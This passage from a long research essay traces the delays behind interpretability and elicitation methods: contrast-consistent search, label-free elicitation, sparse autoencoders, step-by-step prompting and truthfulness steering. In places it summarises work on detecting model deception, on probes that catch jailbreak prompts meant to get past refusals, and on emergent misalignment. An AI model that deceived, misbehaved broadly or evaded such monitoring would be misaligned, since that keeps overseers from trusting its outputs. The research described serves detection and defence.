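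Truth is also a product of this kind. If a is 1 for a favourable review and −1 for an unfavourable one, the text is true exactly when a × l = 1. A normalisation that removed every such product would therefore remove truth too. Another researcher doubted that models usually store products like this, and the first agreed that extending the explanation to other cases was speculative.

Further experiments used more natural distractions. When the prompt included a random opinion from a character called Alice, CCS and PCA predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe may have detected only whether the word "positive" or "negative" matched the one Alice used, rather than her opinion. Their next test avoids that problem with prompts in which Alice answers questions about a text's topic correctly unless the topic is a company, because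 she dislikes capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS probes then gave Alice's wrong answer for new texts about companies, while PCA mostly still gave the correct one.

Burns had anticipated part of this objection. He expected a future model to represent what a human would say as well as its own beliefs, but guessed that there would be only a few such features. Even with 1,024 of them, picking out the right one would take only ten bits of information. One could also test the candidates on questions too hard for people. A feature for human opinion should give probabilities close to 50 percent on those questions, while the feature for the model's own belief should give probabilities close to 0 or 100 percent.

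Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the number is small, since a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people. A reader of Burns's account gave a more extreme example, in which a model stores ten unrelated facts along ten separate directions. A probe could then label each fact true or false independently and always give its negation the opposite label, which allows 2¹⁰ = 1,024 consistent probes. The test on hard questions also has a weakness, because people are sometimes confident and wrong, as the bridge inspectors were.

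The experiments are limited because Chinchilla had learned only to predict human text, so it may not have had a view of its own separate from the views it was imitating. A version of T5 trained to follow instructions gave similar results, but only when Alice's opinion was repeated and emphatic. The team had hoped to build a deception detector with CCS. Afterwards they put the chance that CCS would be directly useful for alignment below 5 percent, and the chance for the wider family of consistency methods at about 30 percent.

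### Elicitation without labels since 2025

Work on the problem continued with methods that use a model's predictions instead of a probe. Wen and colleagues, who include Burns, introduced internal coherence maximisation (ICM) in June 2025. It searches for a set of labels that the model finds easy to predict from one another:

score = α × (sum of the log probabilities of each label, given the others) − number of contradictions

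Here α sets the balance between the two parts. If the model gives each of four labels a probability of 0.9, the log probabilities sum to 4 × ln 0.9 = −0.42. At 0.5 the sum is −2.77, so labels that follow a recognisable pattern score higher. Labelling everything "true" would also be predictable, so the penalty for contradictions is meant to prevent it. The search begins with about eight random labels, then adds or revises one at a time, usually keeping a change only if the score improves.

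Models trained on ICM's labels matched models trained on correct labels for school mathematics and common misconceptions. ICM identified which of two blog posts a man had written with 80 percent accuracy, compared with 60 percent for people. Wen and colleagues also used ICM to help train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. That assistant was about as good on average as one trained with Anthropic's usual human labels, though worse at mathematics and coding.

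ICM can find only concepts that are already prominent in the model. When Wen and colleagues defined good poems as those that mention the sun, ICM did no better than guessing. Anthropic adds that ICM doesn't work with long inputs, because the model has to read many examples at once.

As with the early methods for steering GPT-2, a more elaborate procedure came first, and much simpler methods later did nearly as well. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (January 2026), Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues gave the model a few examples with random labels. This closed 53 to 93 percent of the gap between prompting without examples and prompting with many correctly labeled ones. Feeding the model's own predictions back as examples, after removing contradictions, closed 83 to 100 percent.

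Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM. In one attempt, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75 percent and then fell to about 46 percent. They also found that the procedure was not fully unsupervised in the test on misconceptions, because its rule for contradictions used the correct labels to decide which answers had to agree. They used the same rule in their own simple methods for comparison.

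These datasets are also easier than the problem that motivated the research. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) introduced harder ones and found no method that was reliable on them. When a character in the prompt agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. Most lost less than 2 points when the tense of a solution changed, presumably because tense is less prominent in the activations. When the task was to judge whether politicians' statements were accurate, almost every method sorted the statements by political leaning instead.

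Many methods also gave confident answers to political questions that have no factual answer. These errors are easy to see in a test, but in real use nobody would have the correct answers, so a failure could go unnoticed.

*Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) shows that CCS can also fail when the numbers of true and false answers are unequal, and notes that Burns and colleagues used only balanced datasets. The normalisation step may be the cause. If "Yes" is correct for every question, all the "Yes" texts are true, so subtracting their average removes information about truth along with information about the word. Canavan and colleagues confirmed that CCS did much worse when every solution in its training set was correct. But it did as well as usual, or better, when every solution was wrong, which this explanation does not predict.

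Detecting malicious computer commands is a realistic case of imbalanced data, since nearly all examples are harmless. When at least 99 percent of the training examples were harmless, no method that relied on those examples had an AUC above 0.75. A probe trained only on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter version.

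## Sparse autoencoders, an old method applied to language models

To use a probe, a difference vector or CCS, a researcher must first decide what to look for. A sparse autoencoder finds thousands of directions at once, and someone works out afterwards what each one means. Researchers also applied it to language models late, and a first trial took few resources. But unlike the other techniques, it then attracted a great deal of work, and researchers still disagree about how useful it is.

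### How it separates mixed features

Single neurons are often hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A likely cause is superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. The overlap causes little interference as long as few features are active at once.

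A sparse autoencoder is a network with one hidden layer that learns to reproduce an activation x from a short list of ingredients. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used this version:

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α × (|c₁| + |c₂| + …)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each row of M is a direction of length 1, c lists how much of each direction the activation contains, and x̂ is the reconstruction. The first part of the loss is the squared error. The second, called an L1 penalty, adds to the loss for every active hidden unit, so training pushes most of them to zero.

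Suppose three hidden units have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (3, 4). Adding 3 times the first direction to 4 times the second reproduces the activation exactly, and so does 5 times the third. With α = 1, the first reconstruction has a penalty of 7 and the second a penalty of 5. If the model often produces activations along (0.6, 0.8), the autoencoder can lower its loss by giving that direction its own hidden unit. This is why the method might recover the model's features. It might also fail, because the loss only rewards short descriptions, and the shortest description need not use the model's features.

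The penalty also makes features look weaker than they are. If a feature's true value is 5, reducing it to 4.5 adds 0.25 to the squared error but lowers the penalty by 0.5. Some later versions, called TopK, avoid this by keeping a fixed number of the largest values and setting the rest to zero.

### From photographs to transformers

The loss is more than two decades older than the language models. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, Olshausen and Field (1996) asked why cells in the visual cortex respond to short edges at particular angles. They took small patches from ten photographs of the American northwest and looked for 192 patterns that could rebuild any patch using only a few patterns at a time. Most of the resulting patterns were edges like those the cells respond to. One of the sparseness penalties they tried was the sum of absolute values,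 now called the L1 penalty.

Their method, sparse coding, solves a separate optimisation problem for every image. An autoencoder instead uses a single quick calculation for each image. *Position* (2025) traces sparse autoencoders for images back to 2011. By then, researchers lacked only a suitable language model to apply them to.

In the mid-2010s, Arora, Li and colleagues applied sparse coding to word vectors. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (2016), they argued that the vector for "tie" is roughly a weighted sum of vectors for the garment, the drawn match and the act of tying, with more weight on the more common senses. To test this, they merged each of a thousand pairs of words into one artificial ambiguous word. For one standard type of word vector, the predicted vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 with the real ones, where 1 means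 the same direction. Sparse coding then recovered the separate senses using about 2,000 shared directions for topics such as clothing or sports matches.

*Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (Yun, Chen and colleagues, 2021) was the first paper to apply sparse coding to a transformer's activations. It appeared in March 2021, a little over two years after Google released BERT, the model it studied, and Olshausen took part in the work. One direction separated "left" as a verb from its other uses about as well as a version of BERT trained to label parts of speech. Another responded to unit conversions such as "56 inches (140 cm)", which Yun and colleagues had not expected. They pointed out that probes can't reveal structure a researcher hasn't thought of, which later became a main argument for sparse autoencoders.

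If this was the first trial, the discovery lag was fairly short, but few researchers followed up on the work. Yun and colleagues had presented the method as a way to visualise a model, and researchers had no widely shared problem that it might solve. Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* gave them one in September 2022. It showed how superposition could arise and suggested dictionary learning, the general name for this family of methods, as a way to undo it.

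Conjecture, an AI safety company, tried a sparse autoencoder within months. Its *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* describes tests on artificial activations with twice as many features as dimensions. The autoencoder recovered the true features, which slightly surprised the team because they had thought it might reach a low loss with the wrong ones. Other researchers they spoke to had also been unsure. So low expectations seem to have contributed to the delay, as they did for CCS.

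The same method gave unclear results on a small language model. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge continued the work in January and February 2023 in *Minor sparse coding update*. *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* calls their update promising, at least for extremely small models, and reports that Trenton Bricken at Anthropic had also replicated the experiments on artificial data.

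### The papers of 2023

Cunningham and colleagues then used the method successfully on two small public models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. A training run took less than an hour on one GPU. GPT-2-small, released in 2019, is between the two models in size, so a similar trial was probably feasible that year, nearly four years before Conjecture's report.

Cunningham and colleagues measured whether the features made sense by having GPT-4 describe each one from examples of text that activated it. A second model used the description to predict the feature's activity on other text, and the score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity. The features scored higher than those from PCA and other standard methods in the early layers, but hardly any higher in the last layer. One feature responded only to apostrophes, and removing it made the model less likely to write "s" next. Nobody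 could have automated this scoring in 2019, but a person could have read the examples for a few dozen features.

The autoencoder also lost information. When the team replaced the activations in one layer of Pythia-70M with its reconstructions, perplexity rose from 25 to 40. They found no clear point at which more sparsity suddenly began to hurt, which they took as some evidence that there is no single correct way to split up the activations.

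Anthropic's team first spent a significant amount of time trying to build models without superposition, but gave up when neurons still responded to several unrelated things. They also tried more powerful dictionary learning methods, but chose the autoencoder because it could handle far more data and was less likely to find features that the model could not access. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion activations from a one-layer model and found that more data made the features sharper. But they never found a satisfactory measure of whether the autoencoder was working.

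### The scale-up

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4, only nine months after Cunningham and colleagues published. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes how OpenAI used another on GPT-4o to study why training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave more widely.

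| Study | Model | Features | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | Pythia-70M | about 1,000 in the main test | 5 to 50 million |
| Bricken and colleagues | One-layer model | up to 131,072 | 8 billion |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4 | 16 million | 40 billion |
| *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* | GPT-4o | 2.1 million | 136 billion |

Most academic groups could not afford training on this scale. Google DeepMind (2024) therefore released hundreds of ready-made autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models. According to *Gemma Scope* (2024), each was typically trained on 4 or 8 billion tokens. For the successor, Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters in total.

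### Comparisons with linear probes

By 2025, researchers were asking whether sparse autoencoders did anything useful that simpler methods could not. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested them on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). They picked the 16 or 128 autoencoder features that differed most between the two classes and fitted a linear probe to those instead of the raw activations. If the features matched real concepts, this probe should be less likely to learn accidental patterns, especially when labelled data is scarce.

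They simulated a user who tries several methods and keeps whichever does best on validation data, then tested whether adding autoencoder probes to the options improved the result. With plenty of balanced data, the user picked an autoencoder probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Adding the probes also did not help on average when there were few examples or the classes were unbalanced. When labels were wrong, autoencoder probes had no advantage over ordinary ones, and they often did worse when the test data differed from the training data. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team recalls repeatedly finding promising results that disappeared once they tried hard to build a strong baseline.

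A Google DeepMind team reached a similar result in March 2025 on a task closer to practical safety work. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful requests, including ones disguised with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on jailbreaks that were not in their training data. A probe on a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. A probe on about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse on new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Ordinary probes also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstructions than on the original activations, so the autoencoder had probably discarded relevant information.

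Autoencoder features also did poorly at steering, falling far short of prompting in AxBench. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) also describes a test of making a Llama model answer in a chosen language. Difference in means scored 84.5 on the raw activations and 42.3 on autoencoder features, though the two versions acted on different layers.

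Sam Marks, who had studied truth directions with Tegmark, objected to the conclusions people drew from the probing tests. He argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not beat an ordinary probe, because the tests measure whether a classifier generalises better when it relies on only a few concepts. This is a fair objection to treating the result as proof that the features are wrong, but a weaker defence of the method's usefulness, since someone who wants to detect harmful requests can use the better probe. Neel Nanda, who worked on both studies, replied that he had changed his mind because of several failures taken together, known defects in the features and a lack of convincing successes.

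### Features that look meaningful

The usual measures of quality may also have made the features look better than they were. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared fully trained autoencoders with ones that kept some parts random.

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
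| Detecting concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing the model's knowledge | 0.72 | 0.73 |

In one variant, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. That still leaves room for learning, since a direction can be 0.8 times a random vector plus 0.6 times a learned one at right angles to it. The comparison therefore shows that good scores are weak evidence that trained features come from the model, though it doesn't show that the features are meaningless. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reports the related problem that quality scores were broadly similar for trained and untrained language models.

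Korznikov and colleagues also ran a test like the one that had encouraged Conjecture, but with 32 times as many features as dimensions instead of twice as many. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four types of autoencoder recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, although they explained 71 percent of the variation in the data. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 43 percent. Conjecture's early success may therefore have depended on working with an easier problem than the one found in real language models.

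### Changes of course

Smith and colleagues lowered the priority of fundamental research on sparse autoencoders and suggested that the field had somewhat over-invested in them, but they did not abandon the method. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* repeats that such research is a lower priority while releasing a larger set of autoencoders than before. Others are revisiting the older method, and *Beyond SAEs* (2026) tests a form of sparse coding on the same 113 tasks.

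The strongest remaining case for sparse autoencoders is that they can help researchers find out what to look for. *Position* recommends using them to discover unknown concepts, where labelled probes don't help. Smith and colleagues used them to notice that formatting differences in their data, such as prompts ending in brackets, revealed the answers. Even for this use, the advantage is uncertain, because Kantamneni and colleagues could find similar flaws with simpler methods.

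An early trial on GPT-2 would have needed few resources, but it could not have settled any of this. It would probably have produced some sensible-looking features, which later tests showed to be weak evidence. Lamsiyah and colleagues reviewed 138 studies of sparse autoencoders in language processing. If each took 1,100 hours, the rough guess made earlier for the activation addition paper, the total would be about 150,000 hours, or 75 years of full-time work. Researchers would still have had to do most of that work if they had started earlier.

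## "Let's think step by step" as a comparison from capabilities research

Most of the techniques so far come from alignment and from the study of how neural networks work internally. Both fields are small, so a shortage of people could explain the delays. Capabilities research, which tries to make AI systems better at tasks, has far more people and money. If it also overlooked easy-to-try techniques for years, we can't conclude from a long delay alone that alignment researchers were short of time.

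The best-known simple trick in capabilities research is adding "Let's think step by step" after a question. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) showed that this made large language models far better at arithmetic. Anyone who can type a question into a model can try it, without writing code or modifying the activations.

### Why the sentence works

A transformer sends every token through the same number of layers, so it can do only a limited amount of calculation before it writes the next token. In one of the test problems, Adam buys 13 tickets at a fair for 9 dollars each and has 4 left after riding the ferris wheel. To give the cost of the ride immediately, the model has to subtract and multiply in a single pass. If it first writes that Adam used 9 tickets, it can take that number from the text and only has to multiply.

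In *NN Inner Monologue*, the writer Gwern Branwen explains the benefit of writing out steps with a simple formula. If a problem takes n steps and the model gets each one right with probability P, it gets the whole problem right with probability Pⁿ. With five steps, raising P from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the chance of a correct answer from 59 to 95 percent. Writing out the steps can raise P because each step is easier than the whole problem. But a model with P = 0.5 would solve only 3 percent of five-step problems, so writing out the steps does little for a weak model. Branwen also suggests that models don't do this unprompted because people rarely show all their working in the text that models learn to imitate.

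Kojima and colleagues queried the model twice for each question. The first prompt was the question followed by "Let's think step by step", and the model wrote out its reasoning. The second prompt repeated the first prompt and the reasoning, then added "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". A program took the first number in the model's response. They tested 17 models on 12 datasets. The results below are for text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions.

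| Test | Direct answer | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| MultiArith, word problems with several steps | 17.7% | 78.7% |
| GSM8K, harder school mathematics | 10.4% | 40.7% |
| Joining the last letters of four names | 0.2% | 57.6% |
| Following a coin through four possible flips | 12.8% | 91.4% |
| AddSub, easier arithmetic | 72.2% | 69.6% |
| CommonsenseQA, everyday knowledge | 68.8% | 64.6% |

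The coin result exaggerates the benefit. Each question has only two possible answers, so guessing should be right about half the time. A score of 12.8 percent suggests that the model often didn't answer in the expected form. When Kojima and colleagues asked for the answer in different words, the score without reasoning was 53.8 percent. The same change raised the score without reasoning on MultiArith only to 22.7 percent, so the gain in arithmetic is real.

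Reasoning in words also caused some new mistakes. On Adam's problem, the model correctly worked out that the ride cost 81 dollars. It then subtracted this from the 117 dollars he had paid for all the tickets and answered 36.

The exact wording was not critical with this model, so a researcher who had the general idea would not have needed much luck to find a phrase that worked. On MultiArith, "Let's think about this logically" scored 74.5 percent and the single word "First," scored 77.3. But "Don't think. Just feel." scored 18.8, about the same as adding no sentence.

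### From a text game to published papers

OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in May 2020 but did not release the model, and people had to apply to a closed test to use it directly. They could still use it indirectly through AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran partly on GPT-3 and let players type whatever they liked. A subscription cost about 6 dollars a week. Marginal Revolution's blog post *GPT-3, etc* (July 2020) reproduces a reader's email about players who used custom prompts to make the game write code and teach pharmacology.

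According to Branwen, players and early users of OpenAI's service found in July 2020 that GPT-3 failed at most simple arithmetic, but that they could often coax it through the sums in a fictional dialogue. Branwen's *GPT-3* describes one case in which the character doing the sums was Holo, a wolf girl from an anime series. In an April 2026 article, Alex Reisner, a staff writer at *The Atlantic*, credited gamers on the forum 4chan with inventing the technique. The email from July 2020 confirms that people were using the game in this way, but its examples don't include arithmetic, so dating the arithmetic to that month depends on Branwen's later account.

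Some players understood the method well. *How far away is this from being implementable?*, by oceaninthemiddleofanisland, recommended breaking problems into smaller steps and reported that this worked for algebra, simple arithmetic and programming. Having several fictional people discuss a problem also helped, because they could correct one another, but neither approach got GPT-3 to rhyme.

Such reports were hard to evaluate because nobody had counted successes and failures over a fixed set of problems. *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly* describes leading the game's model through adding a list of numbers, and estimates that any patient person could repeat this in an hour. But a reader who pasted in the same kind of question got a muddled answer. A researcher who saw these posts had little reason besides curiosity to follow them up.

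A similar prompt was in print by February 2021, fifteen months before "Let's think step by step". In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) argued that GPT-3 sometimes did much better without examples in the prompt than with them. As Kojima and colleagues acknowledge, they also demonstrated the prompt "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps" on a simple arithmetic problem, but did not measure how well it worked. When Kojima and colleagues later tested it on MultiArith, it scored 72.2 percent, nearly as high as "Let's think step by step".

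*Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) trained models to write intermediate results into a "scratchpad" for tasks from long addition to running computer programs. In January 2022, Wei and colleagues replaced the training with a few examples in the prompt, each with its reasoning written out, and called this chain-of-thought prompting. With eight examples, text-davinci-002 scores 93.0 percent on MultiArith, higher than with "Let's think step by step." But the examples have to suit the task. When Kojima and colleagues took them from a test of everyday knowledge, the score was 27.0 percent.

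| Step | Date | Time since GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | |
| Step-by-step dialogues in AI Dungeon | July 2020 | 2 months |
| "Splitting it into steps", not measured | February 2021 | 9 months |
| Scratchpads | December 2021 | 1 year 7 months |
| Worked examples with reasoning | January 2022 | 1 year 8 months |
| "Let's think step by step" | May 2022 | 2 years |

If the players count as the first trial, the discovery lag is about two months. The other 22 months are more like the slow uptake of the wheeled suitcase, because somebody had already tried the idea but researchers had not yet measured its effect.

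### How much access and weak models explain

Restricted access accounts for part of those 22 months. As late as June 2021, Branwen advised people to wait for OpenAI's permission or use GPT-J, a much smaller public model. The game was a poor substitute because its developers had trained the model further on adventure stories and secretly used GPT-2 to write the first reply to any custom prompt. Zappable's *GPT-3* (2020) describes a blogger's disappointing first test of the game, which by default used a mixture of GPT-2 and GPT-3.

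A researcher who got access to GPT-3 in June 2021 had eleven months to publish before Kojima and colleagues did. Kojima's team ran almost all its GPT-3 experiments in April and May 2022 and posted the paper in May, so the work was quick. Access also can't explain why the people who had it from the beginning, including OpenAI's own staff, published nothing similar in 2020. They may have known about the effect and kept it to themselves, or not thought it worth a paper.

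Kojima and colleagues ran the same test on older models, so model quality can be checked directly. These are the models' scores on MultiArith, in percent.

| Model | Direct answer | With the sentence | Examples without reasoning | Examples with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | 3.2 | 2.2 | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 2.7 | 2.5 | not tested | not tested |
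| Original GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 1.5 | 2.3 | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| Original GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.3 | 19.0 | 8.1 | 44.3 |
| text-davinci-001 | 8.0 | 47.8 | 14.0 | 36.8 |
| text-davinci-002 | 17.7 | 78.7 | 33.7 | 93.0 |

The sentence did nothing for GPT-2, so in this case, unlike that of steering, researchers lost nothing by not trying it in 2019. GPT-J would also have been useless to anyone who followed Branwen's advice. The largest original GPT-3 did respond. On a hundred problems, a researcher could have expected about 3 correct answers without the sentence and 19 with it, or 8 and 44 with the two kinds of examples. Nobody would have mistaken that for chance. (This assumes that the model OpenAI offered under the same name in 2022 was the one from 2020.)

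The training data for text-davinci-002 run to June 2021, so the famous 78.7 percent result was impossible before then, and its lag is under a year. The weakness of earlier models explains why the trick looked so much less impressive in 2020, but not why nobody published a measurement.

Habit explains some of the remaining delay. Kojima and colleagues observe that the field took examples in prompts for granted, and that Wei and colleagues did not report how models performed without them. This can account for the four months between the two papers, but not for the year and a half before January 2022, because researchers could have added reasoning to the examples without breaking the habit.

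The longer gap probably had more to do with the habit of treating reasoning as something a model had to learn through further training. Kojima and colleagues list several papers that took this approach, the earliest from 2019. Researchers had likewise steered GPT-2 with gradients before anyone tried subtraction. Poor results from simple prompts may have reinforced the assumption, although arr.am's *GPT-3* (2020) had already warned that a failed prompt doesn't show that the model can't do the task.

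### What the comparison says about researcher hours

A well-funded field with plenty of people took about twenty months to measure a large effect that was easy to measure. Throughout that time it had a model that showed the effect and public reports from hobbyists, and from February 2021 it also had a paper containing a suitable sentence. It isn't obvious that more hours would have helped, since people were already spending many hours on GPT-3 and on arithmetic. A long delay in alignment is therefore weaker evidence of a shortage of hours.

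Two years can also be seen as short. Steering by subtraction came about four years after the first GPT-2, and contrast-consistent search came more than three years after T5. Capabilities researchers also moved fast once they had a published result. Six months after Kojima and colleagues' paper, *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) used an automated search to find a longer version of the sentence, which raised the score on MultiArith to 82.0 percent and on GSM8K to 43.0 percent.

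By 2023, according to Branwen, developers routinely trained models on step-by-step reasoning that other models had written. Models trained specifically to reason were new in 2024, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). In May 2026, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics. Developers are now moving some reasoning out of words again. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth" to work outside the sequential thinking of most reasoning models. Money and competition probably explain much of the speed of this progress, and alignment research had less of both.

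One pair of delays is too little evidence to choose between these readings. Suppose capabilities research devoted ten times as many hours as alignment research to trying new tricks, and every hour in either field had the same small chance of success. The average wait in capabilities research would be a tenth as long, but individual waits vary a great deal. The chance that the larger field would still take at least half as long as the smaller one is 1 / (1 + 10 × 0.5), or about 17 percent. That is roughly what happened, with two years against four. This is some evidence against hours as the main cause, but an outcome with that probability is not very surprising. People also remember this trick because the delay was embarrassing, and capabilities researchers may have found many others within weeks.

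How much the delay mattered is also uncertain. Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) argued that the gap between the hobbyists' discovery and wider knowledge of it drastically slowed AI progress. A commenter on the LessWrong post asked what justified the word "drastically". Results from older models give some reason for doubt. Even with the sentence added, the original GPT-3 got 81 percent of the MultiArith problems wrong, so the trick was interesting to researchers but of little use in a product.

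The players are the best evidence in this case that the number of hours people spend experimenting matters. Many people were typing odd things into GPT-3 for fun, and some of them found the effect within weeks, using a worse version of the model than researchers had. No similar crowd was experimenting with steering. AI Dungeon also ran on GPT-2, but its players could change only the text, so they could not have tried adding one activation to another, however long they played.

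## How many people were looking, and why several groups arrived together

A larger field might have shortened the delays in alignment research. By how much depends on how many people were already in the field, what they worked on and whether they duplicated each other's work. The steering methods of 2023 are useful evidence because several groups developed similar techniques within months of each other, after four years in which nobody had.

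### A model of the wait

Suppose N researchers each run k cheap experiments a year. A share a of the experiments is about the question of interest, and each of those has a chance p of being the right one. The discovery then arrives at an average yearly rate of:

r = N × k × a × p

The expected wait is 1/r years. With N = 100, k = 10, a = 0.01 and p = 0.05, the field runs 1,000 experiments a year, 10 of them on the question, so r is 0.5 and the expected wait is two years. With 500 researchers, r rises to 2.5 and the wait falls to 0.4 years, or about five months.

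These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured a or p for any of the techniques. The wait would also fall to five months if the field stayed at 100 people and either a rose to 5 percent or p rose to 25 percent. The wait depends only on the product of hours (N × k), attention (a) and ideas (p), so a single lag isn't enough to separate their effects.

A single lag doesn't even determine the product precisely. If the right experiment turns up at random, the chance that nobody has run it after t years is e^(−rt). With an expected wait of two years, there is therefore a 14 percent chance that nobody has run it after four. A lag of four years is compatible, at the 95 percent level, with any expected wait from 1.1 to 158 years.

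The model also keeps p constant, which is unrealistic. If nobody has thought of subtracting one prompt's activations from another's, p is close to zero, and five times as many researchers running other experiments would barely shorten the wait.

### Counting the researchers

In the most detailed early count, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, McAleese (2022) estimated that there were 277 technical AI safety researchers, with a range of 99 to 558. McAleese listed organisations and estimated how many people at each one did this work, using staff pages, LinkedIn and answers from employees, and counting two half-time researchers as one. The total includes about 80 people from outside those organisations. Most were authors on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, and McAleese checked them one by one.

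Figures for earlier years are closer to informed guesses.

| Year | Technical researchers | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| About 2012 | 5 | Recollection |
| 2017 | 30 | Rough estimate |
| 2020 | 50 | Press report |
| 2021 | Fewer than 100 | Conference talk |
| 2022 | 277 | List of organisations, plus independent researchers |
| 2025 | 620 | List of organisations |

McAleese also estimated growth of 28 percent a year since 2000, but much of that curve comes from assuming that each organisation grew in a straight line from zero at its founding to its size in 2022. *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* reaches a similar total, but this adds little confidence because one of the three estimates it combines reworks McAleese's list, giving 267.

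The figure for 2025 covers 68 active organisations. It probably misses many academics, because it counts only people at organisations known for AI safety. For example, it includes 10 people from Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, while someone who works there estimates 18.

The number of people working on alignment depends on how alignment is defined. Nguyen and peterbarnett wrote in *PSA* (June 2026) that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent AI. Their short list included the Alignment Research Center, parts of Google DeepMind and some scattered individuals. A commenter who also included work on interpretability, oversight and honesty in present models counted a few hundred people. That broader definition suits this question better, since probes and steering are work on present models.

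Even so, the field was tiny compared with academic research on language. The 2019 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, one of several large conferences, received about 2,900 papers. At the time there were perhaps 50 technical alignment researchers.

Research hours look scarce or plentiful depending on which of these groups N includes. A four-year wait corresponds to r = 0.25. If only 50 alignment researchers could have made the discovery, each running 10 experiments a year, then a × p was about 1 in 2,000. If we add an illustrative 5,000 language researchers, a × p was about 1 in 200,000. In the second case, there were plenty of hours, but almost none went to the right experiment.

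The count should include language researchers, because they had GPT-2's activations and already used linear probes. The people who came closest to plain subtraction before 2023, Dathathri and colleagues and then Subramani and colleagues, worked on text generation, not alignment. A larger alignment field might have reached subtraction sooner, but thousands of able people elsewhere had the same opportunity and also missed it.

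### Inference-time intervention

In June 2023, a month after Turner's team published its GPT-2-XL results, a group at Harvard presented a related method in *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023). They wanted to make a language model more truthful when it seemed to represent the right answer internally but didn't output it. Kenneth Li, the first author, had also led the first Othello-GPT study.

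The method works on attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information from one token to another. Each layer has many heads running in parallel, and each head adds its output to the residual stream.

1. Take questions with true and false answers, and record each head's output at the end of every question-answer pair.
2. Fit a linear probe to each head, and keep the heads whose probes best separate true answers from false ones.
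3. For each of these heads, find a direction θ from false answers to true ones. This can be the probe's own direction or the difference between the two averages.
4. While the model writes its answer, shift every selected head along its direction at each token.

The shift is:

new head output = old head output + α × σ × θ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the head's output along θ, meaning how much it normally varies in that direction, and α is the strength. If σ is 0.2 for one head and 0.5 for another, α = 10 shifts the first by 2 and the second by 5, so each shift stays in proportion to the head's usual range.

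The questions came from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions. In LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, probes on many attention heads did no better than chance, but the best probe separated true from false answers with 83.3 percent accuracy, about 40 percentage points higher than the accuracy of the model's own answers. On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, the method raised truthfulness from 32.5 to 65.1 percent.

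A model can score well on truthfulness by replying "I have no comment" to everything, so Li and colleagues also measured how informative the answers were. Stronger intervention made the model more truthful but less helpful, and they let the user choose the strength. Their method needs as few as 40 labelled examples, while activation addition needs two prompts.

### Vectors that carry a task

Two other groups came to similar methods while working on a different question, how language models pick up a task from examples in the prompt. This ability is called in-context learning. For example, given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a model can answer "Yellow" without further training.

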